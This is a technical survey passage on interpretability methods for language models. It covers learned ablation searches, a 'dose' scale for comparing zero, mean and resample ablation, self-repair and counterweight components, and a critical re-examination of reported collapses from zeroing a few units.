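A zero score doesn't show that the part was unused. Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use the information when there is no noise. They also warn that when an image contains several instances of an object, the search may discard some of them because the others are enough, as with neurons A and B. After the search, the classifier usually gave the target class a probability close to 1, which they take to mean that the noise had removed only evidence against that class. A neuron that lowers the target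 class's probability could therefore get a low score under their loss, even though it affects every prediction.

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mixture of signal and noise to GPT-2, but avoids that problem by penalising divergence between the noisy model's predictions and the original model's. It learns one $\lambda$ for each attention head, or for each connection between components, and trains all of them together on a whole task. The components with the highest $\lambda$ form the circuit. The method doesn't require corrupted prompts, and Bian and colleagues report that it finds smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods on name completion and on a task about which year could end a war.

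The formula allows each MLP neuron to have its own $\lambda$. A search over these values would find a set of neurons that is enough for the task, with any duplicates left out. It would need a final test with the chosen neurons fully on and the rest fully replaced, because training used only mixtures.

### A signed perturbation trained on arbitrary labels

In Appendix G of their paper, Ahmad and colleagues describe a search for the smallest change that reverses a model's answer about whether a statement is true. To avoid simply making the model prefer the word "False", they trained on labels with no meaning of their own.

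Each training bundle has a true statement and a false one that differ only in the fact they assert. It also has two arbitrary labels, such as K and M. Twelve worked examples in each prompt establish which letter stands for which verdict, and the bundle includes both assignments:

| Meaning of the letters | Right answer for the true statement | Right answer for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| K = true, M = false | K | M |
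| M = true, K = false | M | K |

A perturbation that always favours K would be wrong on half of these prompts. A perturbation that reverses the verdict on all four has to affect how the model combines the truth of the statement with the meaning of the letters.

Ahmad and colleagues perturb a model along singular directions. They use singular value decomposition to split each MLP's output matrix, and the matrices of the attention heads, into perpendicular output directions. They then learn how much to add along each direction in every layer, at the last token only. Each MLP direction mixes contributions from many neurons, so the search doesn't identify individual neurons.

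The same perturbation has to work with both signs. Added with one sign, it should make the model treat a statement as true, and with the other sign as false. On a true statement, the first sign must preserve the right letter and the second must flip it. On a false statement, the roles are reversed. Each bundle thus gives four preserve cases and four flip cases. In every case, the loss is the negative logarithm of

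$$\frac{P(\text{wanted letter})}{P(K) + P(M)}$$

The total loss is the sum of the flip average, the preserve average and a penalty on the expected number of open Hard-Concrete gates. The perturbation has one learned strength for true statements and another for false ones, and each strength applies to both flipping and preserving. If preserving had its own strength, the optimiser could set it to zero, since the unperturbed model already gives the right answer.

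Training runs for 35 epochs (passes through the training data). The sparsity penalty is absent in the first epoch, then rises from zero in each of three phases, reaching a weight of 0.0009 in the first phase, 0.01 in the second and 1 in the third. The model's own weights stay frozen. Ahmad and colleagues trained one perturbation per model, with a single random seed, using only bundles in which the model had answered all four prompts correctly.

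They describe the flip loss as certifying sufficiency and the preserve loss as certifying necessity, but the second claim is too strong. If the model stays right when the perturbation pushes it further towards the right answer, that shows only that the perturbation has a consistent sign. Showing that the model needs those directions would require removing the information in them.

The loss also ignores every token except the two letters. Suppose the perturbation disrupts everything else, so that K falls from 90% to 0.1% and M rises only to 0.9%. M now has 90% of the probability shared by the two letters, so the loss is low, as it would be for a good flip, although the model gives 99% of its probability to other tokens. The penalty on side effects in De Cao and colleagues' search would be large in this case.

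### One full reversal in four models

For the final test, Ahmad and colleagues removed the worked examples and asked directly whether each statement was true or false. They applied the perturbation at twice its trained strength. The table shows the average logit for "True" minus the average logit for "False", before and after the perturbation. In a complete reversal, the first column would become negative and the second positive.

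| Model | True statements | False statements | Sides reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.69 → −0.99 | −12.07 → 2.28 | Both |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.28 → 0.41 | −5.22 → 1.67 | False statements only |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.60 → 2.40 | −4.17 → 0.08 | False statements only |
| Mistral-7B | 4.60 → 4.23 | −6.99 → −0.65 | Neither |

On Ahmad and colleagues' own strict test, the perturbation reversed the verdict in one model out of four. This conflicts with the training recipe in the same appendix, where they write that the doubled strength flips the verdict in all four. They may have meant a looser criterion, or the letter task on which they trained the perturbation, but they don't explain the difference.

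General damage to the model could explain several of the partial results. Disrupting a model's ability to judge truth would shrink both margins towards zero, and most of the changes for Llama and Mistral look like that. Qwen's result on both sides and Gemma's on false statements go clearly past zero, so they are better evidence of control. Moving from arbitrary letters to a direct question also makes this a harder test than using new sentences from the same template. However, the test includes statements from the training data, so it isn't a clean held-out test.

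Ahmad and colleagues mainly use the perturbation to check whether later components react in the same way to different disturbances, which doesn't require a full reversal. They looked for components that pushed against the right verdict or had no effect in the untouched model, but pushed toward it after a disturbance. Of 31 such components, 15 made this change on both true and false statements under all three disturbances: a counterfactual swap of the main neurons' values, the learned perturbation, and the two combined. The combined test isn't independent of the others, but the agreement between the swap and the perturbation makes it less likely that these 15 reacted only to some peculiarity of one method.

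### How a search can create an effect

A flexible search may produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses. The best-known version of this objection concerns subspace patching, which copies only the component of a layer's activation vector along a chosen or learned direction from one run to another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching along such a direction can produce the behaviour by activating a dormant pathway.

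For example, suppose neuron A is +1 on plural sentences and −1 on singular ones, but no later layer uses it. Neuron B is 0 on all of these sentences, but later layers would respond if it changed. Neuron C is also +1 on plural sentences and −1 on singular ones, and the model uses it to choose the verb. The plural verb's logit exceeds the singular verb's by C + 2B.

Replacing A's value on a plural sentence with its value from a singular sentence changes nothing, because no later layer uses A. Replacing B's value also changes nothing, because B is 0 in both sentences. But if the researcher copies only the sum A + B from the singular sentence, the sum becomes −1 while the difference A − B stays at 1, so A becomes 0 and B becomes −1. The plural verb's lead then falls from 1 to −1, and the model predicts the singular verb. The sum appears to carry grammatical number, although neither A nor B normally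 affects the choice of verb.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this argument in a reply. They show that explanations most people would accept as correct can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and they attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute does not affect the arithmetic of the example. It is still unclear how often learned directions in real models work this way, and whether a pathway that is inactive on one set of prompts is really dormant or just has a different function.

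Searches over individual neurons can have the same problem if they also learn the replacement values. In the example, a mask could select only B and set it to −1. This small change reverses the answer on every plural sentence, including new ones, even though counterfactual ablation of B would have no effect.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study methods that learn a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm, then test the mapping by swapping values between inputs. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. On the name-completion task, their non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A mask with five constants is far less flexible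 than these mappings, so the result doesn't refute De Cao and colleagues, but it does show that a successful search is weak evidence unless the researcher has limited what the search can do.

### Controls for a learned search

Each of the usual controls addresses a different way a search can mislead. The table compares the results of the two searches for the smallest change.

| Control | What it can expose | De Cao and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues, Appendix G |
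|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Memorised prompts | New sentences of the same kinds | New prompt format, but some statements from training |
| Repeated runs | Arbitrary choices between equally good solutions | Up to 25 runs, and five retrained models | One run per model |
| Limit on size | Too much freedom | Number of units | Penalty on open gates |
| Other predictions | General damage | Penalty at every position | Only two labels count |
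| Untrained model or shuffled labels | A search that succeeds without learned structure | None reported | None reported |

Testing on held-out prompts is the most common control, but it doesn't address the objection about dormant neurons, because setting B to −1 works as well on new sentences as on old ones. Repeated runs wouldn't help either if B were the easiest solution every time. De Cao and colleagues found between four and five units on average in the five retrained models and flipped 88.7% of predictions. This shows that the search is reliable, but not that the models normally use those units to make the choice.

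Sutter and colleagues' experiment shows that an untrained model is a good control for a learned mapping. It is less suitable for a search that only has to flip an answer, because an untrained model rates the two verb forms almost equally and a tiny change can reverse their order. The researcher should therefore compare the strength of the intervention as well as its success. Schulz and colleagues instead randomised their classifier's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and checked that the importance maps changed. The maps from two older methods stayed similar even with much of the network randomised, so they can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

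Shuffled labels test whether a search can fit a pattern that isn't there. The researcher assigns the wanted answers to prompts at random and runs the same search with the same limits. If the search succeeds on the training prompts, it has enough freedom to memorise them. This control suits searches whose replacement values depend on the prompt. A search for fixed constants would pass almost automatically, because constants have little chance of fitting random labels. An arbitrary target is a more demanding control for constants. If five units with learned values can also make the model produce an unrelated word, their control over verb number is weak evidence of what they normally do.

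The search should limit the learned values as well as the number of neurons, since a single neuron can have a large effect if it can be set to −3. As with optimal ablation, a comparison with random neurons is fair only if the random neurons get trained values too. Schulz and colleagues test their rankings twice, removing the most important parts of an image first in one test and the least important first in the other. A ranking can do well on the first test by finding places where any change disrupts the network. It does well on the second only if the remaining parts are enough for the network to give the right answer.

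The most direct way to check whether the search created an effect is to discard the learned values and apply counterfactual ablation to the neurons that the search selected. In the example, B stays at 0 and the effect disappears, whereas C goes from +1 to −1 and the verb changes. If the effect remains, the neurons can produce it with values that the model generates by itself.

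## Putting different interventions on one scale

The terms "zero ablation" and "mean ablation" specify the value that replaces a neuron's activation, but not the size of the change. Setting a neuron to zero is a small change if its activation was 0.1 and a large one if it was 10, and the same neuron can have either activation depending on the prompt. If zero ablation does more harm than mean ablation, this may only be because zero was further from the original activation. Ahmad and colleagues propose a measure of strength, the dose, that applies to any replacement value.

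### Converting a replacement value into a dose

The dose requires a pair of prompts that differ only in the feature under study, such as a true statement and a false one. Write $a(x)$ for the neuron's activation on the current prompt, $a(x')$ for its activation on the partner prompt, and $m$ for the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\,(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

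The dose $\lambda$ measures how much of the neuron's normal signal remains. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, as in the intact model. A dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, which is counterfactual ablation. The activation moves by $(1-\lambda)/2$ of the gap between the two values.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2. On the true statement, the denominator is 1 − 3 = −2, and zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0) / (−2) = −2. On the false statement, the denominator is 3 − 1 = 2, and the dose is +2.

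| Replacement | Value written | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of a balanced set | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of a set with three true statements for every false one | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The partner's value | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron past its value for a false statement when the statement is true, and doubles the neuron's normal signal when the statement is false. The same thing happened to the Colosseum neuron, which had the same two activations.

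A constant produces equal and opposite doses on the two kinds of prompt, because only the sign of the denominator changes. Their average is zero for any constant, so it is better to report the dose for each kind of prompt separately. A constant can give the neuron its "false" value on every prompt or its "true" value on every prompt, but swapping the two values requires a replacement that depends on the prompt.

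### Where zero, mean and resample ablation land

Zero ablation is neutral on this scale only if the midpoint is zero. Ahmad and colleagues found that the midpoint was rarely zero for neurons specialised for their task, classifying statements as true or false.

Mean ablation with a balanced reference set had a dose near 0 on average, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on individual prompt pairs. Large doses occur when a neuron's activations on the two prompts are close together. For example, if the activations are 2.1 and 1.9 and the dataset average is 2.5, replacing the first activation with the average gives a dose of 5, although the activation changes by only 0.4.

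The dose measures a move relative to the neuron's usual signal for the feature, so a large dose is not always a large disturbance. If later layers respond in proportion to the activation, a move of 0.4 has the same effect whatever the dose. If the neuron has no usual signal for the feature, the formula divides by zero. It makes sense to report the raw change as well.

A very large dose can still be useful as a warning that an effect is weak evidence. The capital-city neurons in Yavuz's experiment had activations of around 2.5 that hardly differed between questions. For a pair with activations of 2.50 and 2.38, zero ablation has a dose of about −41, so any effect at that dose does little to show that the neuron distinguishes one capital from another.

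With resample ablation, the dose depends on which replacement is drawn. If half of the possible replacements come from true statements and half from false ones, the dose is near 1 about half the time, which changes almost nothing, and near −1 the rest of the time, which is a full swap. The variance of the dose would be 1 if every draw landed exactly on one of those two values, but Ahmad and colleagues measured 1.35 to 2.48 for their main neurons. If the replacements come from general text instead, and the neuron's average there is close to zero, resampling amounts to zero ablation with added noise.

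They also placed mean ablation on this scale for two attention heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small that copy names in the name-completion task. Both heads had a median dose within 0.03 of zero, but mean ablation was much more erratic for one of them, with 40% of pairs having doses outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with 8% for the other.

### Simpler measures of strength

Many behaviours have no natural partner prompt. For these, researchers can divide the change in activation by the neuron's standard deviation over a reference distribution. This works for any neuron and any text, but the standard deviation includes variation unrelated to the feature. Suppose the neuron with activations of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one has a standard deviation of 4 over general text. Zero ablation on the true statement moves it by only 0.75 standard deviations, even though this takes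 it well past its value on the false statement. Over a reference set containing only these two prompts, the standard deviation is 1, so the same ablation moves the neuron by 3 standard deviations.

Another option is to multiply the activation by a fraction $c$, where 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 is zero ablation. This requires neither a partner nor a reference set, but it treats zero as the absence of a signal. Halving the example neuron's activations gives 1.5 on the true statement and 0.5 on the false one. These are doses of −0.5 and 1.5, so halving reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one.

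Multiplying works better for a neuron with an activation of 10 on French text and 0 on English text. The dose on a French prompt is $2c - 1$, so halving the activation moves it to the midpoint and zeroing it produces the English value. On English prompts, the activation stays at 0.

Researchers can also adjust two methods until they change the output by the same amount, then compare how much each one harms the model's performance on unrelated text. This compares side effects fairly, but it can't test whether the neuron matters, because the researcher has fixed the size of the effect in advance. The change in the output is also an unreliable measure of how strong the intervention was, since later components can cancel part of its effect.

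### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

This cancelling is called self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues named one form of it the Hydra effect. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, they found that ablating a layer did less damage than removing only its direct effect on the answer, for most prompts and layers. They had expected ablation to do at least as much damage, since it might also disrupt later layers.

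In one of their examples, ablating attention layer 18 by resampling made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which would otherwise have been an obvious explanation for these changes.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation reduces a head's direct effect by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

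They found self-repair in all seven models, mainly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism and identified two that contribute.

The first is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution counts for more. If no later component changes, the logit changes by

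$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head loses a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared without any later head or neuron responding.

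The size of this effect depends on the ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Averaged over heads in many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough guide. They suggest either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation. If the normalisation isn't frozen, a difference between zero and mean ablation may partly come from how much each shortens the stream.

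The second mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, involves individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the other $0.7x$ looks like repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair, but these neurons varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

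### What a curve shows that one ablation cannot

In the anti-erasure example, the neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation. It stops opposing the head only because the signal it responds to is gone. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of existing opposition, and they call a component that responds this way a counterweight.

The alternative is a standby, a component that does nothing until the main one fails. McGrath and colleagues' toy model, in which a later component rises from 0 to 5 as soon as $x$ departs from its usual value, contains a standby. A single ablation may not distinguish it from a counterweight. Suppose that a counterweight contributes $-\lambda$ logits, while a standby contributes nothing at doses above 0.25 and 1 logit at lower doses. Their contributions rise above those in the intact model as follows:

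| Dose given to the main component | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the counterweight's contribution | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Rise in the standby's contribution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who tested only a dose of 0 would see a rise of 1 logit in both cases. At a dose of 0.5, only the counterweight has responded.

A counterweight would also make self-repair look noisy under resampling. With a dose near 1 on some draws and near −1 on others, the counterweight's contribution would rise by about 0 or 2 logits depending on the draw, and by 1 on average. Some of the variation Rushing and Nanda observed may have come from their ablation in this way, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this on the same heads and text.

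### Measuring the response in four models

Ahmad and colleagues traced such curves in instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the four models on which they tested their learned perturbation. For each model, they kept between 478 and 598 pairs of true and false statements, all of which the model judged correctly. They again measured the gap between the "True" and "False" logits, but reversed its sign for false statements so that a positive margin always meant a correct verdict.

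In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that support the right verdict on both kinds of statement. Llama has one core neuron and the others have two. They set the core to a series of doses and measured the margin, which the table gives as the sum for a true statement and its false partner:

| Dose given to the core | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 7.8 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
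| −1 (full swap) | 3.7 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| −3 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| −5 | −6.8 | −5.6 | −15.8 | −10.5 |
| −7 | −12.3 | −7.1 | −23.4 | −15.9 |

A full swap removes 53% to 57% of the margin, but the right verdict still leads on average in every model. Running only that swap and counting wrong answers could therefore suggest that the core hardly matters. Llama and Gemma look alike at −1, but the complete curves show that Llama's margin keeps falling by about 5 logits per step, while Gemma's falls by less each time. Doses below −1 set the core to values more extreme than those on either prompt, so the reversal at −3 shows what the core can do when a researcher forces it, but not what it does on ordinary text.

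To find out how later components respond, they added a second intervention. While holding the core at a given dose, they replaced one later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, with the core at the same dose relative to that prompt. The resulting fall in the margin is the component's contribution. A negative contribution means the component was pushing against the right verdict.

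They found that the contribution $E$ of a component $r$ is close to a straight line in the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

They call this the affine law. The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core is at the midpoint. The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a "relay", which passes on the core's signal. They fitted one slope for both kinds of statement and a separate intercept for each, using only doses of 1, 0 and −1.

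One of the strongest counterweights is an MLP neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, whose output vector promotes the word "wrong". Adding its contributions on true and false statements gives these values:

| Dose given to the core | Measured contribution | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| −1 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| −3 | 3.26 | 3.93 |
| −5 | 3.77 | 6.84 |
| −7 | 3.94 | 9.75 |

In the intact model, this neuron lowers the summed margin by about 2 logits. The line predicts that it still lowers the margin by 0.44 when the core is at the midpoint. Ablating the core to the midpoint would therefore make the neuron appear to repair about 1.5 logits of damage, even though it would still lower the margin. At −1, the core supports the wrong verdict, and the neuron now supports the right one because it still opposes the core. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the line greatly overestimates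 it.

### How strong the evidence for the law is

Of 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 passed the test, including 49 of 54 MLP neurons. A component passed if its slope was reliably different from zero, however poorly the line fitted. In a version of the fit with one intercept for both kinds of statement, the line explained only 7% of the variation for one component that passed. Passing is therefore better evidence that a component responds to the core than that it responds in a straight line.

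Ahmad and colleagues ran a better test at doses of 0.5 and −0.5 after fitting the lines. The lines explained 65% of the variation in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. These doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so any smooth curve should do fairly well. Joining the measured points on either side cut the squared error to about a quarter of the lines' error, and a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth. The real responses are slightly curved, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that this test doesn't single out a straight line.

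The gradual response matters more for the question of self-repair. But each point on a curve is an average over hundreds of pairs, which can hide sudden changes. If every pair had a standby that switched on at a different dose, and those doses were spread evenly between 1 and −1, the average would be a straight line. Many of these components already oppose the right verdict in the intact model, which is stronger evidence against standbys.

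The network's weights are further evidence of a standing connection. Components whose input vectors aligned more closely with the core's output vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the weights didn't predict whether a component was a counterweight or a relay. Alignment was also about as closely related to a component's contribution in the intact model as to its slope. The main counterweights responded the same way in the models' base versions, before instruction training.

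Counterweights outnumbered relays by 52 to 16, but this ratio may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. When they tested the published name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads that the core could influence followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The head with by far the steepest slope was one that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing the token the model is about to predict.

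Ahmad and colleagues also checked the final normalisation and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights they examined, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its partner's doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues state that their check doesn't carry over to deletion.

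They present the release of standing opposition as the only explanation of self-repair, which is a broader claim than their experiments support. Their main study covers one task and reads one token, and they claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1. They also can't exclude true gating, in which a component has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Finding such a component would refute the general claim. Looking for one requires testing components that appear idle, at several doses and on each prompt separately.

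## What happened when reported findings were retested with gentler interventions

The most dramatic results of zero ablation come from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They set between 3 and 45 units to zero in each of 21 language models, and most of the models stopped producing sensible text. They didn't repeat the test by replacing the units' values with averages or with values from other inputs, but several partial tests in their appendices suggest that much of the damage comes from using zero as the replacement value.

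### A handful of zeroed units

Qin and colleagues first ran each model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, adding random noise to the token embeddings 100 times. They ranked the model's units by how far their activations moved on average. Then they zeroed the top unit, the top two, and so on, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. Finally, they measured the damage on longer test sets, including WikiText-103:

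| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 → 1.58 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 → 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 → 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 → 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 → 101 |

The word "collapse" covers very different amounts of damage here. Qwen2.5-32B became about 14 times worse, and its perplexity didn't rise a hundredfold even when the search continued to 1,000 units.

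Some of the other perplexities are too high to be explained by missing information. Llama 3 models choose from about 128,000 tokens, so a model with no information about the next token could give every token the same probability and have a perplexity of about 128,000. With four units set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity twelve times that. It must be putting most of its probability on wrong tokens, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Ten of the 21 models had a perplexity above the size of their vocabulary.

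Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after the ablation. One of these was GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%. The ablated Llama model answered every sample question with a string of backslashes. A score of zero therefore shows that the model could no longer write an answer, but not whether it still had the knowledge.

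### What the zeroed units are

Most of these units belong to a part of the MLP called the down-projection, the matrix that turns the MLP's hidden values into an update to the residual stream. Qin and colleagues call them neurons, but they are probably not neurons in the sense used here. The down-projection computes

$$o_k = \sum_j a_j\, w_{jk}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is entry $k$ of its output vector. Zeroing neuron $j$ removes one term from every output $o_k$. Zeroing the output $o_k$ removes what all the neurons in that layer contribute to one coordinate of the residual stream. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, each layer has 8,192 neurons and 3,072 such outputs.

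The paper never states which of the two it means, but there are two reasons to think the units are outputs. It describes the down-projection as returning representations to the model's embedding space, which describes the matrix's output. It also treats the units of two earlier matrices, the up-projection and the gate projection, as separate kinds of neuron. Those matrices compute the linear and gate products that a gated neuron multiplies together. Setting either product to zero makes the neuron's activation zero, so the experiments on those units already amount to zero ablation of ordinary MLP neurons.

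The paper's total of 1.1 billion neurons for Qwen2.5-72B doesn't settle what the paper counts as a neuron, because it is far too large for either MLP neurons or down-projection outputs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that the model has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP neurons each, or about 2.4 million in total.

Zeroing ordinary neurons did much less damage. Qin and colleagues ranked the units of the up and gate projections by their reaction to noise and zeroed the top ones:

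| Model | Perplexity before | Top 10 zeroed | Top 100 zeroed | Top 1,000 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.2 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.9 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 307.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 497.6 |

The paper calls this mild degradation, although both Llama models exceed the tenfold rise that it elsewhere defines as a collapse. Zeroing 1,000 random up-projection units in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity to 113 on average, with a standard deviation of 191 across 100 draws. This wide spread suggests that a few draws included a unit with a very large effect. The table of random results for the gate projection repeats figures from the ranked experiment, so it can't serve as a control.

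### The collapse needs every unit in the set

For two of the smaller models, Qin and colleagues zeroed every possible combination of the four units they had found. The ranges show the best and worst combination of each size:

| Units zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
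| Three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing one of a group of four units raises the average loss by at most 0.03 nats, and zeroing three raises it by at most 0.33. Zeroing all four raises it by 11.4 nats.

They explain the jump by proposing that the units form a tightly coupled circuit, in which each unit's function depends on the others. If that were right, losing one unit should disable the rest, but removing any single unit barely affects the model. The results fit better with the four units being duplicates, since any one of them is enough to keep the model working. The results would also fit four units that jointly keep some quantity above a level that later layers need.

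Either way, testing the units one at a time would have led a researcher to dismiss all four. The joint test shows that the model can't work when all four are set to zero. It doesn't show whether the model depends on the information they carry or only on their values being nonzero.

### Shrinking the units without removing information

The most useful evidence on that question is an experiment that Qin and colleagues ran for another purpose. They wanted to confirm that zeroing was the most destructive choice, so they multiplied the critical units' activations by a range of factors. They used the seven units found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the three found in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B:

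| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Multiplying an activation by 0.3 removes no information about the input, since dividing by 0.3 recovers the original value. Perplexity still rises to 2,194 in one model and 11,940 in the other. The increase in loss is 44% of the increase from zeroing the activation in the Llama model, and 92% in the DeepSeek model. At least at this factor, all of the harm comes from giving later layers values of the wrong size.

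The results for negative factors are stronger evidence against the idea that zeroing simply removes something. Reversing the sign moves each activation twice as far as zeroing it does, but the Llama model's perplexity rises only to 25.8. Multiplying by −5 moves the activations six times as far as zeroing and still does far less damage. Later layers apparently depend on these values being large, and much less on their sign.

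The residual stream's length could explain this, because normalisation enlarges whatever remains when the stream gets shorter. If a few coordinates account for most of the length, shrinking them shortens the stream, but changing their sign leaves its length about the same. This is a conjecture, because Qin and colleagues don't report how large the units' activations normally are.

They conclude from the scaling experiment that zeroing is the most effective way to disturb these units. That makes it a good choice for finding a model's weak points, but it is also a reason to doubt zeroing as a test of what the units contribute, since a more harmful replacement is more likely to add harm of its own.

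### Agreement across numerical precisions

Qin and colleagues tested whether their result was a numerical artefact by repeating the ablation in three small models with numbers stored at 16, 32 and 64 bits. Perplexity hardly changed with the precision. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 1.73 million each time. They also found no infinite or undefined values. These checks rule out rounding and overflow as causes of the collapse.

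They also conclude that the units can't be "scale outliers", meaning units whose activations are unusually large. The test can't show that, because it writes the same zero at every precision. Setting the Colosseum neuron to zero makes Paris win by 4 logits whether the computer keeps three decimal places or thirty. Zero is an unsuitable replacement because the neutral value is 2, and more precise arithmetic only reproduces its effect more exactly. A researcher has to look at the units' normal activations to find out whether they are outliers, and write in a different value to find out whether the zeros caused the damage.

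The paper reports two further checks on normalisation. In the first, "RMSNorm values" changed by exactly zero after the ablation in all three models. RMSNorm is the normalisation step these models use. Zeroing the units changes the residual stream, so its length in later layers should change at least slightly. The zero difference suggests that the researchers recorded something the ablation can't affect, such as RMSNorm's learned weights.

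In the second check, they removed the normalisation from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B at a time while keeping the four units at zero. Perplexity stayed between about 67,000 and 3.8 million. But they don't report what removing the same normalisation does to the intact model, and the other layers still normalise the stream in every run. Neither check rules out the explanation based on the stream's length.

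### Massive activations under zero and under the mean

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) described a few values in the residual stream that are enormously larger than the rest. They occur in fixed coordinates and at particular tokens, often the first one, and they barely change from one text to another. The model collapsed when these values were set to zero, but worked almost as well as before when they were set to their averages.

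These values are a large-scale version of the constant neuron from the first section. But setting them to zero doesn't always cause a collapse. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that suppressing some massive activations does little harm.

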